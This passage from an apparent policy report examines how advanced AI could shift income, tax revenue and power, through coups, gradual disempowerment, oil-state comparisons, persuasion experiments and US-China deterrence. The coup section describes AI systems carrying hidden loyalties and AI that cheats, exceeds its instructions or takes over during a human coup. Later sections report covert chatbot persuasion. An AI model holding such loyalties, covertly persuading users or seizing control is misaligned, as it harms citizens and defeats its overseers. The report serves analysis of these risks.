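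Growiec and colleagues put more weight on who owns the machines. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Growiec and colleagues expect most income eventually to go to the owners of computers and robots. They favour giving everyone a stake in this capital, or taxing it to fund a basic income, because consumption taxes would not change who owns it. Korinek and Lockwood also support public investment funds that buy into AI companies early, as insurance against an unpredictable future.

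Consumption taxes would raise less during a boom in ordinary investment. If people consumed only 45% of GDP because so much went into building machines, replacing lost revenue worth 4% of GDP would take a consumption tax of about 9%. Consumption taxes would fail if AI systems came to own and use resources for purposes that benefited no human consumer. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing the AI systems' capital directly, at about 4% a year in their simplest model.

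Tax revenue from AI profits may also arrive late. Jackson and Kanik find that when one company controls AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers AI displaces. To compensate those workers fully, the government also has to tax people whose pay AI has raised, until the profits alone are large enough to cover the losses.

### Countries that own no AI companies

A country can lose wages to AI without gaining any of the profits. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, 50 of which go to workers. Its companies replace workers who earn 40 of those units with AI rented from abroad, and the displaced workers find no other jobs. If the AI costs as much as the workers did, all 40 units leave the country. If tax rates stay the same, tax revenue falls from 20 units to 10.

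Companies would have little reason to switch to AI unless it were cheaper. If it cost only 10 units, the other 30 would stay in the country as profits or lower prices. If all 30 were profits, tax revenue would be 14.5 units. Such countries would therefore have a large stake in competition between AI suppliers. Models that anyone can download would help, although companies would still have to buy or rent chips to run them. A single supplier could charge high prices and keep much more of the gain. Jackson and Kanik point out that high prices would also slow the replacement of workers.

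For people's incomes at home, Growiec and colleagues note, it makes no difference whether foreigners or the AI systems themselves keep the money.

Consumption taxes can reach some of these earnings, because a government can tax AI services that its residents buy, wherever the supplier is. They don't help much when the lost work was an export. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, it buys the AI service in the United States, so the Philippines has no sale to tax. The Philippine government also loses the tax on the workers' wages and on what the workers would have spent them on. It would need income from other exports, or international transfers, to replace that revenue.

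These countries could also benefit greatly from AI, because cheap medical advice and teaching are most valuable where doctors and teachers are scarce. Such gains would raise living standards even if they brought in little tax, but they wouldn't necessarily reach the people who had lost their jobs.

### Financial losses if AI fails, and if it succeeds

Yango puts private investment in AI in the United States at about $286 billion in 2025. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure, such as data centres, could exceed $5 trillion over five years. About half of that money would come from outside the largest technology companies, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that lenders could suffer losses if the value of AI companies fell sharply.

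If AI earned less than investors expected, the owners of data centres might be unable to repay these loans. Their chips would be poor security, because chip rental prices would fall to about a third of their current level in three years if they returned to their usual rate of decline. Savers would lose money too. The Bank of England noted in October 2025 that five companies made up close to 30% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If those five lost half their value, a pension fund that tracked the index would lose about 15%, even if no other share fell.

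Success could cause losses in a different part of the financial system. Banks lend to professionals because their salaries seem secure. In an ordinary recession, many borrowers who lost their jobs would find similar ones again. Suppose instead that one borrower in 20 permanently loses that salary and stops repaying, and that falling house prices mean the bank recovers only 60% of each of those loans. The bank would lose 2% of everything it has lent. If its capital equals 5% of its loans, it would lose two-fifths of that capital. State pensions that rely on contributions from current workers would also lose income as total pay fell.

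An expected boom should also raise interest rates, which would spread the losses further. A ten-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity would lose about 12% of its value if its real rate rose from 3% to 4.3%. With the same rise, a government with debts equal to its GDP would eventually pay an extra 1.3% of GDP in interest each year. Faster growth would make those debts easier to bear, but only if the government could tax the new income.

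Pension funds that own shares in AI companies would gain if those companies succeeded, which would offset some of the funds' other losses. People whose only large asset is a mortgaged house would have no such protection.

AI could also succeed technically while many of its investors lost money. If several companies offered equally good AI, competition might push prices so low that some of them couldn't repay their debts, yet their customers would still replace workers with AI. Banks would then lose money on data-centre loans and mortgages at the same time. Automation might slow for a while as a result. Edhan and Hellman point out that workers' savings help to finance automation and shrink as workers lose income. This constraint disappears once machines earn enough for their owners to finance further automation without workers' savings.

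### Why a few years is different from a generation

An occupation can shrink gradually without forcing anyone out. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, one in 40 workers retires each year, so employers could halve the workforce over 20 years by hiring nobody. If they wanted to halve it in four years, only a tenth of the workforce would retire in that time, and another 40% would have to leave. The recent decline in hiring of young people looks like the gradual kind of adjustment, which mostly affects people who haven't yet started a career.

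Retraining works only if the new job lasts. In Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, someone who began a two-year course at the start would have about a year of work after finishing it before wages collapsed. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected modest benefits from retraining, but they were imagining people who still had other work to move to.

The decline of American manufacturing shows how slowly people recover even when most of the economy is healthy. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that competition from Chinese imports stopped increasing around 2010, but employment and incomes in the hardest-hit places were still lower in 2019. Workers there could in principle have moved to other regions or industries. AI might affect many regions and industries at once, which would leave workers with fewer alternatives. But a country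 growing quickly because of AI would have far more money to compensate affected workers.

Temporary support could be enough if there is still some work that AI can't do. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks unautomated. Wages collapse within a few years, then start to grow again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. People would need help for about six years, much longer than unemployment benefits usually last.

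The change may be more gradual if computing power is scarce. In Restrepo's model, if companies know how to automate a job but lack the chips, they automate it gradually and total wages rise throughout. If chips are plentiful but the algorithms are missing, each breakthrough can replace a whole group of workers at once, and total wages can drop suddenly. The chip shortage of 2026 looks more like the gradual case, but that could change quickly if a better algorithm let companies do the same work with far fewer chips.

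## Could AI let a small group take or keep power within a state?

AI could help a small group seize power or keep power it already holds. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, who can limit what a ruler does by refusing to cooperate. If AI did most of their work, their refusal would matter much less. The closest historical evidence comes from oil states, where governments that don't depend on their citizens for income have tended to stay authoritarian. The argument that a small group could use AI to stage a sudden coup rests more on reasoning about incentives than on precedent.

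### Why refusal matters

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish between people's explicit influence on the state, such as voting, and the influence they have because the state can't function without them. They think the second kind may matter more, although we rarely notice it because it has existed in every state. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police, and those people can ignore orders or stand aside during an uprising. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers also had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

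An illegal plan is easier to keep secret when it needs fewer people. Suppose a plan needs 100 people, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it. It has only a 13% chance of staying secret. If AI reduces the number of people to ten, the chance rises to 82%. These figures assume that people act independently. In reality they influence each other, but a plan with fewer participants still gives fewer people the opportunity to stop it.

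Adding more copies of an AI system doesn't restore this protection, because if one copy will help, the others probably will too. Likewise, a model that reliably refused to help with a coup would refuse everywhere it was used. How a company trains one model could therefore matter as much as the separate decisions of thousands of officials.

### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

In *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three dangers. A leader could replace people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems, so that they appear to serve an institution but favour one person. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the strongest models. The table applies these dangers to three people who might attempt a coup.

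| Person | Openly loyal AI workforce | Hidden loyalties | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Could replace officials who would refuse unlawful orders | Would need help from inside an AI company | Could claim the best models on grounds of national security |
| General | Would need the agreement of fewer officers | Would need help from a supplier or technical staff | Could keep a secret military system from civilian leaders |
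| Company executive | Could run the company without staff who might object | Has the easiest opportunity, because the company trains the models | Has access before the models go on sale |

An AI company executive may control the best AI but has no army or legal authority, so models secretly loyal to the executive would be most useful if governments and armed forces relied on them. A head of state has the authority but may not control how companies train the models. An alliance between the two would be more dangerous than either alone.

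Exclusive access to the best models becomes more valuable as AI research speeds up. If a company is improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a one-year lead did previously. Outsiders might not know how large the lead is, because the company may not have released its best models.

Current AI is too unreliable to replace a government's staff, since even the best model fails about half of Surge AI's handbook tasks. A president who replaced most officials with such a model would soon have a government that couldn't pay pensions or collect taxes. Robots are also far from replacing soldiers and police, so a coup would still need armed people to take part or at least not intervene. This could remain true for years after AI matches experts at mental work.

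But a leader might succeed by using AI to replace only the few hundred people best placed to block an unlawful order, even if it did their ordinary work badly. The danger therefore depends less on how many government jobs AI has taken over than on whether they include the jobs that let people refuse or block such orders.

### Could the plotters trust the AI?

Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to rely on it when mistakes would be most damaging. Leading models still sometimes cheat or exceed their instructions, and plotters couldn't easily test beforehand how a model would behave during a real coup. This uncertainty might deter careful people.

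Reckless people might attempt a coup anyway, and AI could take over instead. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup could give disobedient AI its best opportunity, because plotters would have to give the AI enormous power and couldn't easily use people to supervise it at the same time. The participant therefore thinks a human coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. If AI does seize a country and hand it to the person who gave the order, developers have evidently made AI obedient. That gives some support to the idea that a takeover by people simply makes a takeover by AI less likely.

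The reply is persuasive when the AI's loyalty is uncertain, but if companies learn to make AI dependably obedient, that obstacle to a coup disappears. Preventing a coup therefore also depends on whether the AI obeys whoever gives the orders or refuses illegal ones. Armed forces may resist AI that refuses illegal orders, because it could fail them in battle by wrongly judging a lawful order to be illegal.

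### How a state could stop needing its citizens

Power could also shift without a coup or anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a government might adopt AI because it is cheaper than officials, applies rules more consistently and helps the country keep up with its rivals. Each step might improve public services. Over time, AI companies would provide more of the tax revenue, AI would do more of the policing, and ministers would ask AI how to write laws and interpret existing ones. People could still vote, but their votes might have little effect on decisions that even politicians no longer understood.

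*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, puts more weight on money. They argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power. AI that replaces workers removes the first reason. For example, parents may still want human teachers for their children, but the government would have less reason to pay for schools.

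The share of government revenue that comes from workers could fall sharply. In the earlier example, the government taxes income from labour at 25% and income from capital at 15%. When workers receive half of all income, they provide 62.5% of the government's revenue. If their share of income fell to 10%, they would provide only about 16%.

Democracies spend heavily on pensions even though retired people pay little or no tax on wages, because retired people vote and younger people expect to retire one day. A country whose citizens had mostly stopped working could support them in the same way. But today's pensioners also have working relatives and neighbours who could strike if the government stopped paying pensions. If few people worked, a strike would do little damage, so everyone would have to rely on elections for protection.

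Replacing lost wages with government payments could make this worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a basic income would solve an economic problem by making people depend on the state, which would give the government leverage over them. Shares in AI companies that people owned outright would be harder for a government to take away than a benefit. But owning shares may not preserve people's influence either. England's landowners were rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs, an example that Kulveit and colleagues take from an essay by Beren Millidge.

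Economists have begun to take these arguments seriously. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines how human-level AI might concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very harmful outcome, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get much of their money from something other than their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. If the argument about AI is right, these governments should be less accountable to their citizens, but researchers have disagreed about whether they are.

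Haber and Menaldo gave the best-known negative answer in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), finding no general tendency for resources to prevent democracy. They used data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past, so that permanent differences between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Sweden couldn't create a misleading link between oil and dictatorship. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had benefited or been unaffected.

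*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated much better contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, authoritarian countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for significant oil from $100 to $500 of oil income per person, the difference was fivefold.

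Andersen and Ross also criticise how Haber and Menaldo interpreted the 53 countries. Many of these countries became more democratic, but so did the rest of the world, and countries without oil progressed much further. This makes Andersen and Ross's account more convincing, and other research supports it. Ross (2015) reviews hundreds of studies and finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* compares the same countries before and after their oil ran down, and finds that the decline made their governments more democratic.

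Oil harmed democracy only once governments controlled the revenue, so it matters who controls the revenue from AI. A state whose AI companies were private and lightly taxed would resemble an oil state before the 1970s, with the companies holding much of the power. If the government nationalised those companies or taxed them heavily, the state would look more like an oil state after 1980. Taxing AI may be necessary to support people who have lost their jobs, but it could also mean the government no longer needs their consent.

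Institutions make a large difference. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. *New evidence on the oil-democracy nexus* finds that the link between oil and weak democracy seems to shrink after accounting for the rule of law, although it remains for oil-dependent economies in the Middle East and North Africa. Guyana discovered a huge amount of oil much more recently, and Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that its politics has not changed in the way the resource curse predicts.

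Authoritarian governments also differ widely in how they treat their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, about $8,000 a year, and each had the same ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats in oil states share more of the wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. AI surveillance could weaken that threat, which is one of the few reasons such rulers have had to share.

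This research is somewhat reassuring for established democracies, because it mostly shows that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power and provides much less evidence on whether new wealth can destroy a strong democracy. But oil may understate what AI could do, because no oil state has been able to do without its people altogether. Norway, an established democracy, gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil and still needs Norwegians to work, run the country and defend it. Oil also eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them, while AI gives them no such reason.

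### Can chatbots change how people vote?

A ruler who still faced elections might try to use AI to win them. AI is already more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation. AI moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. It also increased charity donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did, adding about 21 pence to the average donation from a £1 bonus, compared with their 7 pence.

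AI had this advantage because it could write much more. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

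Seven leading AI models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

But these effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The experiments also paid people to have long political conversations with a chatbot, which few people choose to do.

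A company or government that wanted to use a chatbot to influence the public would have to make it bring up politics unprompted, and people might notice. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

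| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert approach failed partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged users to discuss the economy, 40% of the group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. But among people who received the covert arguments because of the experiment, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of that of an open conversation. A brief remark in a conversation about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

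Users of the persuasive chatbot were also more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it. So in a competitive market, a company that manipulated its users could lose some of them.

A one-point change could still decide a close election. If half of all voters used the same manipulated chatbot and it made 1% of those users switch candidates, the gap between the two candidates would change by one percentage point. But the true effect could be zero. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they thought opinions on it would be relatively easy to change, and they expect a smaller effect on issues that people already feel strongly about.

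The experiment's results apply more to democracies than to dictatorships. Its participants could read other news and use other chatbots, and they could stop using this one when the study ended. A government that controlled every chatbot and news source in a country would have many more chances to repeat its message, and users who noticed the bias would have no alternative source.

### Could voters, courts and rivals stop it in time?

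People will still have a lot of power while AI can do only part of the state's work, and they could use that power to demand laws that protect them later. Whether they would have enough time depends on how fast governments adopt AI. Suppose AI does 5% of a government's work and that share doubles every 28 months. The share would reach about 16% after four years, so voters would have several elections to react. If it doubled every year instead, it would reach 80% within a single four-year term.

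Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would react effectively even if they saw the problem. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to lobby governments and influence public opinion, and a country that limited AI could fall behind others. These pressures would make resistance harder, but it wouldn't necessarily fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled or governments interrupted it, people might keep enough of the work to retain their influence.

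Courts could block an illegal order, but they depend on officials to carry out their rulings. If AI systems did the officials' work, a ruling would be effective only if those systems followed it or someone outside the leader's control could make them comply.

Competition between AI companies makes exclusive access harder to get. Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals on public tests, and Chinese models that anyone can download are not far behind. A president who controlled one company's models might face courts, regional governments and opponents using another company's. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a political contest have equal access, the companies supplying the AI can influence the result by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

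Competition does much less to prevent the gradual loss of influence, and may speed it up by pushing every organisation to replace people. Giving everyone a loyal personal AI would help, but *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that it wouldn't be enough, because people share the world with companies and states that pursue their own goals. In its example, individuals start with 60% of the world's power to act, while companies and states have 20% each. If AI then doubled what individuals could do but multiplied what companies and states could do by ten, because they could afford more computing power, the individuals' share would fall to 23%.

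AI could also make governments easier to supervise. A small parliamentary committee could use it to read every contract a ministry signed, or to compare how officials treated thousands of similar cases. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could find it by asking the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes. A hidden loyalty would be harder to find if it affected the model's behaviour only in rare situations that auditors hadn't thought to test. The auditors would also need access to the models the government actually used, and AI of their own that the government couldn't alter.

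## How could AI upset the balance of power between states?

A state with much better AI than its rivals could develop weapons faster, break into their computers and eventually outgrow them economically. Whether it came to dominate them would depend on how long its lead lasted and whether it could gain something they couldn't soon copy. A rival that feared this might attack first, so AI could cause a war before it had made any state much stronger. The main reasons to expect slower change are nuclear weapons and the years it takes to build factories and retrain armies.

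### How a lead in AI could become power

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million of the best programmers. Three of the five problems, which he drew up with Joel Predd, concern rivalry between states: a sudden "wonder weapon", a broader shift in military and economic power, and instability caused by the race itself. The other two, amateurs using AI to make weapons of mass destruction and AI that acts on its own, could arise even if no state is ahead.

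Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is AI that finds enough flaws in an enemy's software to cripple the enemy's cyber defences in a single strike. This advantage might not last, because the enemy would start repairing the flaws as soon as it noticed the attack.

The broader shift would come from many smaller changes in how armies fight. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, examine four military contests that AI could change: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber offence against defence. The country that invented better AI wouldn't necessarily benefit most from it. For example, if AI made large numbers of cheap drones more useful than a few expensive aircraft, the country with the most factories might gain most.

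Economic growth would change the balance more slowly. Suppose two countries have equal output, and AI raises one country's growth to 20% a year while the other grows by 2%. The faster country would produce 69% of their combined output after five years and 84% after ten. If it grew by only 5% a year, its share after ten years would be 57%.

### When a lead of a few months matters

A lead of a few months is worth more when AI is improving quickly. If capability grows by a factor of g each year, a lead of L months makes the leader's AI better by a factor of:

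g^(L/12)

A country with a four-month lead in AI would have 1.4 times its rival's capability if capability triples each year, and 3.7 times if it grows fiftyfold each year. Even a large advantage in AI may be hard to use in time. If both countries need five years to turn a design into a working weapon, the leader will have the weapon only four months before its rival does. That could decide a war, but only if the leader was ready to fight one in those four months.

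A lead in AI matters much more if the leading state can use it to stay ahead. It could sabotage its rival's data centres or cut off its supply of chips. It could also extend its lead by automating AI research first, but only if each advance speeds up further research enough. If new ideas quickly become harder to find, the rival can catch up by copying ideas that the leader had to discover. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that no level of AI brings supremacy to whoever reaches it a week earlier. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would be unlikely to lose its place as a great power.

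### Why a declining state might attack first

War destroys wealth, so there is usually some peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that rational leaders can fail to reach one because they hide or exaggerate their strength, or because they can't commit to keeping an agreement. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a large and rapid shift in power can prevent such a commitment and so cause war, even if both sides know everything about each other.

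In a simple model, countries A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each period. If they fought today, each would have a 50% chance of winning the whole prize for good. A is developing powerful AI that will raise its chance to 90% from the next period on. War would reduce what each side gets by 0.1 per period.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4, in every period. If it waits, A could give it the entire prize in the current period. But once A is stronger, A can get 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, by fighting, so it won't accept less, which leaves at most 0.2 for B. A would like to promise B more to avoid a war today, but nothing would force A to keep the promise.

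Let F be how much B values all future periods together, compared with the current one. B gains by attacking if:

0.4 × (1 + F) > 1 + 0.2 × F

This is true when F is greater than 3. The current period here runs from B's last good chance to attack until A's power rises. If B values each year 5% less than the year before, F is greater than 3 whenever that period is shorter than about five and a half years. With AI, the period might last only months, so the condition could hold even for a fairly impatient government.

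B would be less tempted if it doubted that A's project would work. If the project fails, the countries remain equally strong, and B could get up to 0.6 per period, because A would accept 0.4. The table shows how B's decision depends on the chance that A's power will rise.

| Chance that A's power rises | B attacks if F is greater than | Longest current period for which B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 5.6 years |
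| 90% | 3.75 | 4.6 years |
| 75% | 6 | 3.0 years |
| 60% | 15 | 1.3 years |
| 50% or less | Never attacks | None |

A verified agreement that kept the two countries equally strong would have the same effect as A's project failing. Suppose B thinks the project has a 75% chance of success, but also sees a 40% chance that an agreement will stop it first. The chance that A's power rises is then 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%, and B should wait. An agreement has this effect only if B believes inspectors would catch A breaking it while B could still respond.

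The losses from war matter just as much. If each side lost 0.2 by fighting instead of 0.1, B could expect 0.3 per period from attacking, the same as it could get after A became stronger, so it would have no reason to attack, however certain it was of A's success. A nuclear war could be far more destructive than that.

The shift in power must also be sudden. In the earlier growth example, the faster-growing country would need more than 13 years to reach 90% of combined output, and its share would never rise by more than about four percentage points a year. If the chance of winning a war followed that share, the two countries could adjust their bargain a little each year without fighting. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts large and fast enough to provoke preventive war have been exceedingly rare. In this model, AI would therefore have to produce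 a wonder weapon, or growth far faster than 20%, to create the danger.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that superintelligence could create a significant risk of war because states cannot make binding promises to each other. Negotiating over AI chips could increase this risk. Powell shows that bargaining can break down when states are dividing a source of power, such as a strategic mountain pass, because giving it up weakens a country in all later negotiations. Advanced chips have the same property if whoever holds them can use them to build better AI.

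### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

Sabotage would be a much cheaper way to stop a rival's AI project than war. The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a form of deterrence based on the threat of such sabotage: mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja start from the claim that no great power would let a rival gain total dominance through superintelligence. Great powers could stop such a project because it depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide, a fragile chip supply chain, and companies with weak security. A rival might begin by secretly sabotaging a training run, then attack more openly if the project continued. Knowing this, each government has less reason to seek dominance.

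Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it can work even if nobody can prove who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states agree on escalation steps in advance and let rivals see enough of a project to judge whether it is dangerous. The original paper also proposed building data centres far from cities.

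Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three are true is therefore about 25%. He thinks the Chinese government may find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin the sabotage and might prefer to catch up by copying American advances.

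#### Could a government see the danger in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies could easily misread a rival's progress. Chips and data centres are visible, but a better algorithm may not be. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. A government might miss a breakthrough like that, or see a large purchase of chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for dominance.

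METR's work at Anthropic suggests how hard the task would be. Even with internal data and the company's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate how much progress had sped up, and a foreign spy agency would usually know much less.

False alarms are a particular problem when real breakthroughs are rare. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. A spy agency raises the alarm 80% of the time if the rival is close and 20% of the time if it isn't. After an alarm, the chance that the rival really is close is:

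0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31%

In the preventive-war example, this is too low to justify an attack, but a frightened government might treat the alarm as proof.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think fully automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the problem. But the measures they propose to solve it, such as inspecting data centres and checking where chips are, require cooperation the two governments have not yet agreed to.

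#### Where is the line?

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, criticizes the comparison with nuclear weapons because a nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas there may be no single moment when an AI project becomes intolerable to rivals. A country could also enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a crisis.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without people. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

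The power grid is an imperfect comparison because everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, whereas companies are automating research gradually and internally. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, and a foreign government would struggle to tell when that share had reached 90%, let alone 100%. A vague threat might still be useful, even if nobody could enforce it exactly, because it could discourage a company from removing people from research altogether.

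#### Would sabotage lead to war?

A country might retaliate after sabotage, especially if people died, or it might ignore the threat of sabotage and continue its project. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues that a country loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the country to spend heavily on protection and would discourage the riskiest methods. If the country continued anyway, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

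*Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that deterrence will slow AI rather than stop it for good. It also warns that if companies learn to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and a government would have no mild way to show that it was serious.

Whether to protect AI projects is therefore disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against strengthening data centres so much that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve little. This approach seems safer if one side's AI will never threaten the other's survival. If it might, a project that nobody can stop would frighten a rival into acting early.

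### The United States and China in late 2026

The best public American models are only slightly better than the best Chinese ones. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the performance gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months and fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. Mozilla estimated that Chinese models with downloadable weights were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model.

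These comparisons cover only released models. American companies have stronger ones in their laboratories, so the true gap may be larger. American companies also have more chips. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete even if it had the same models, since a country with a fifth of the computing power can run only about a fifth as many copies.

Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for any one country to monopolise AI, because a smaller state can download a model that is only months old. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July and published its weights less than two weeks later. An expert interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) called it probably the best model with public weights. WTOP News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) describes American companies using Chinese models too. Foreign governments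 can also use published weights to see what a company had achieved by the time of release, though not what it has built since.

The US and Chinese governments are now each restricting what the other country can use. Chinese companies had been getting around American controls on exporting advanced chips to China by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*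 (2026). With releases a year apart instead of six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three.

The rule could reduce the risk of China gaining a decisive lead, but it might also make China more afraid of an American one. In the preventive-war example, anything that slows B's AI makes the coming shift in A's favour larger. Chip controls are safest if the American lead they create is too small to threaten China's survival, or if the United States can offer to relax them as part of an agreement. The two governments have some common ground for an agreement, since ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both had expressed concern about those risks.

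On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licences for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Countries that rely on Chinese models could keep the ones they have already downloaded, but Beijing would have more control over their access to new ones.

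#### What if someone steals the best model?

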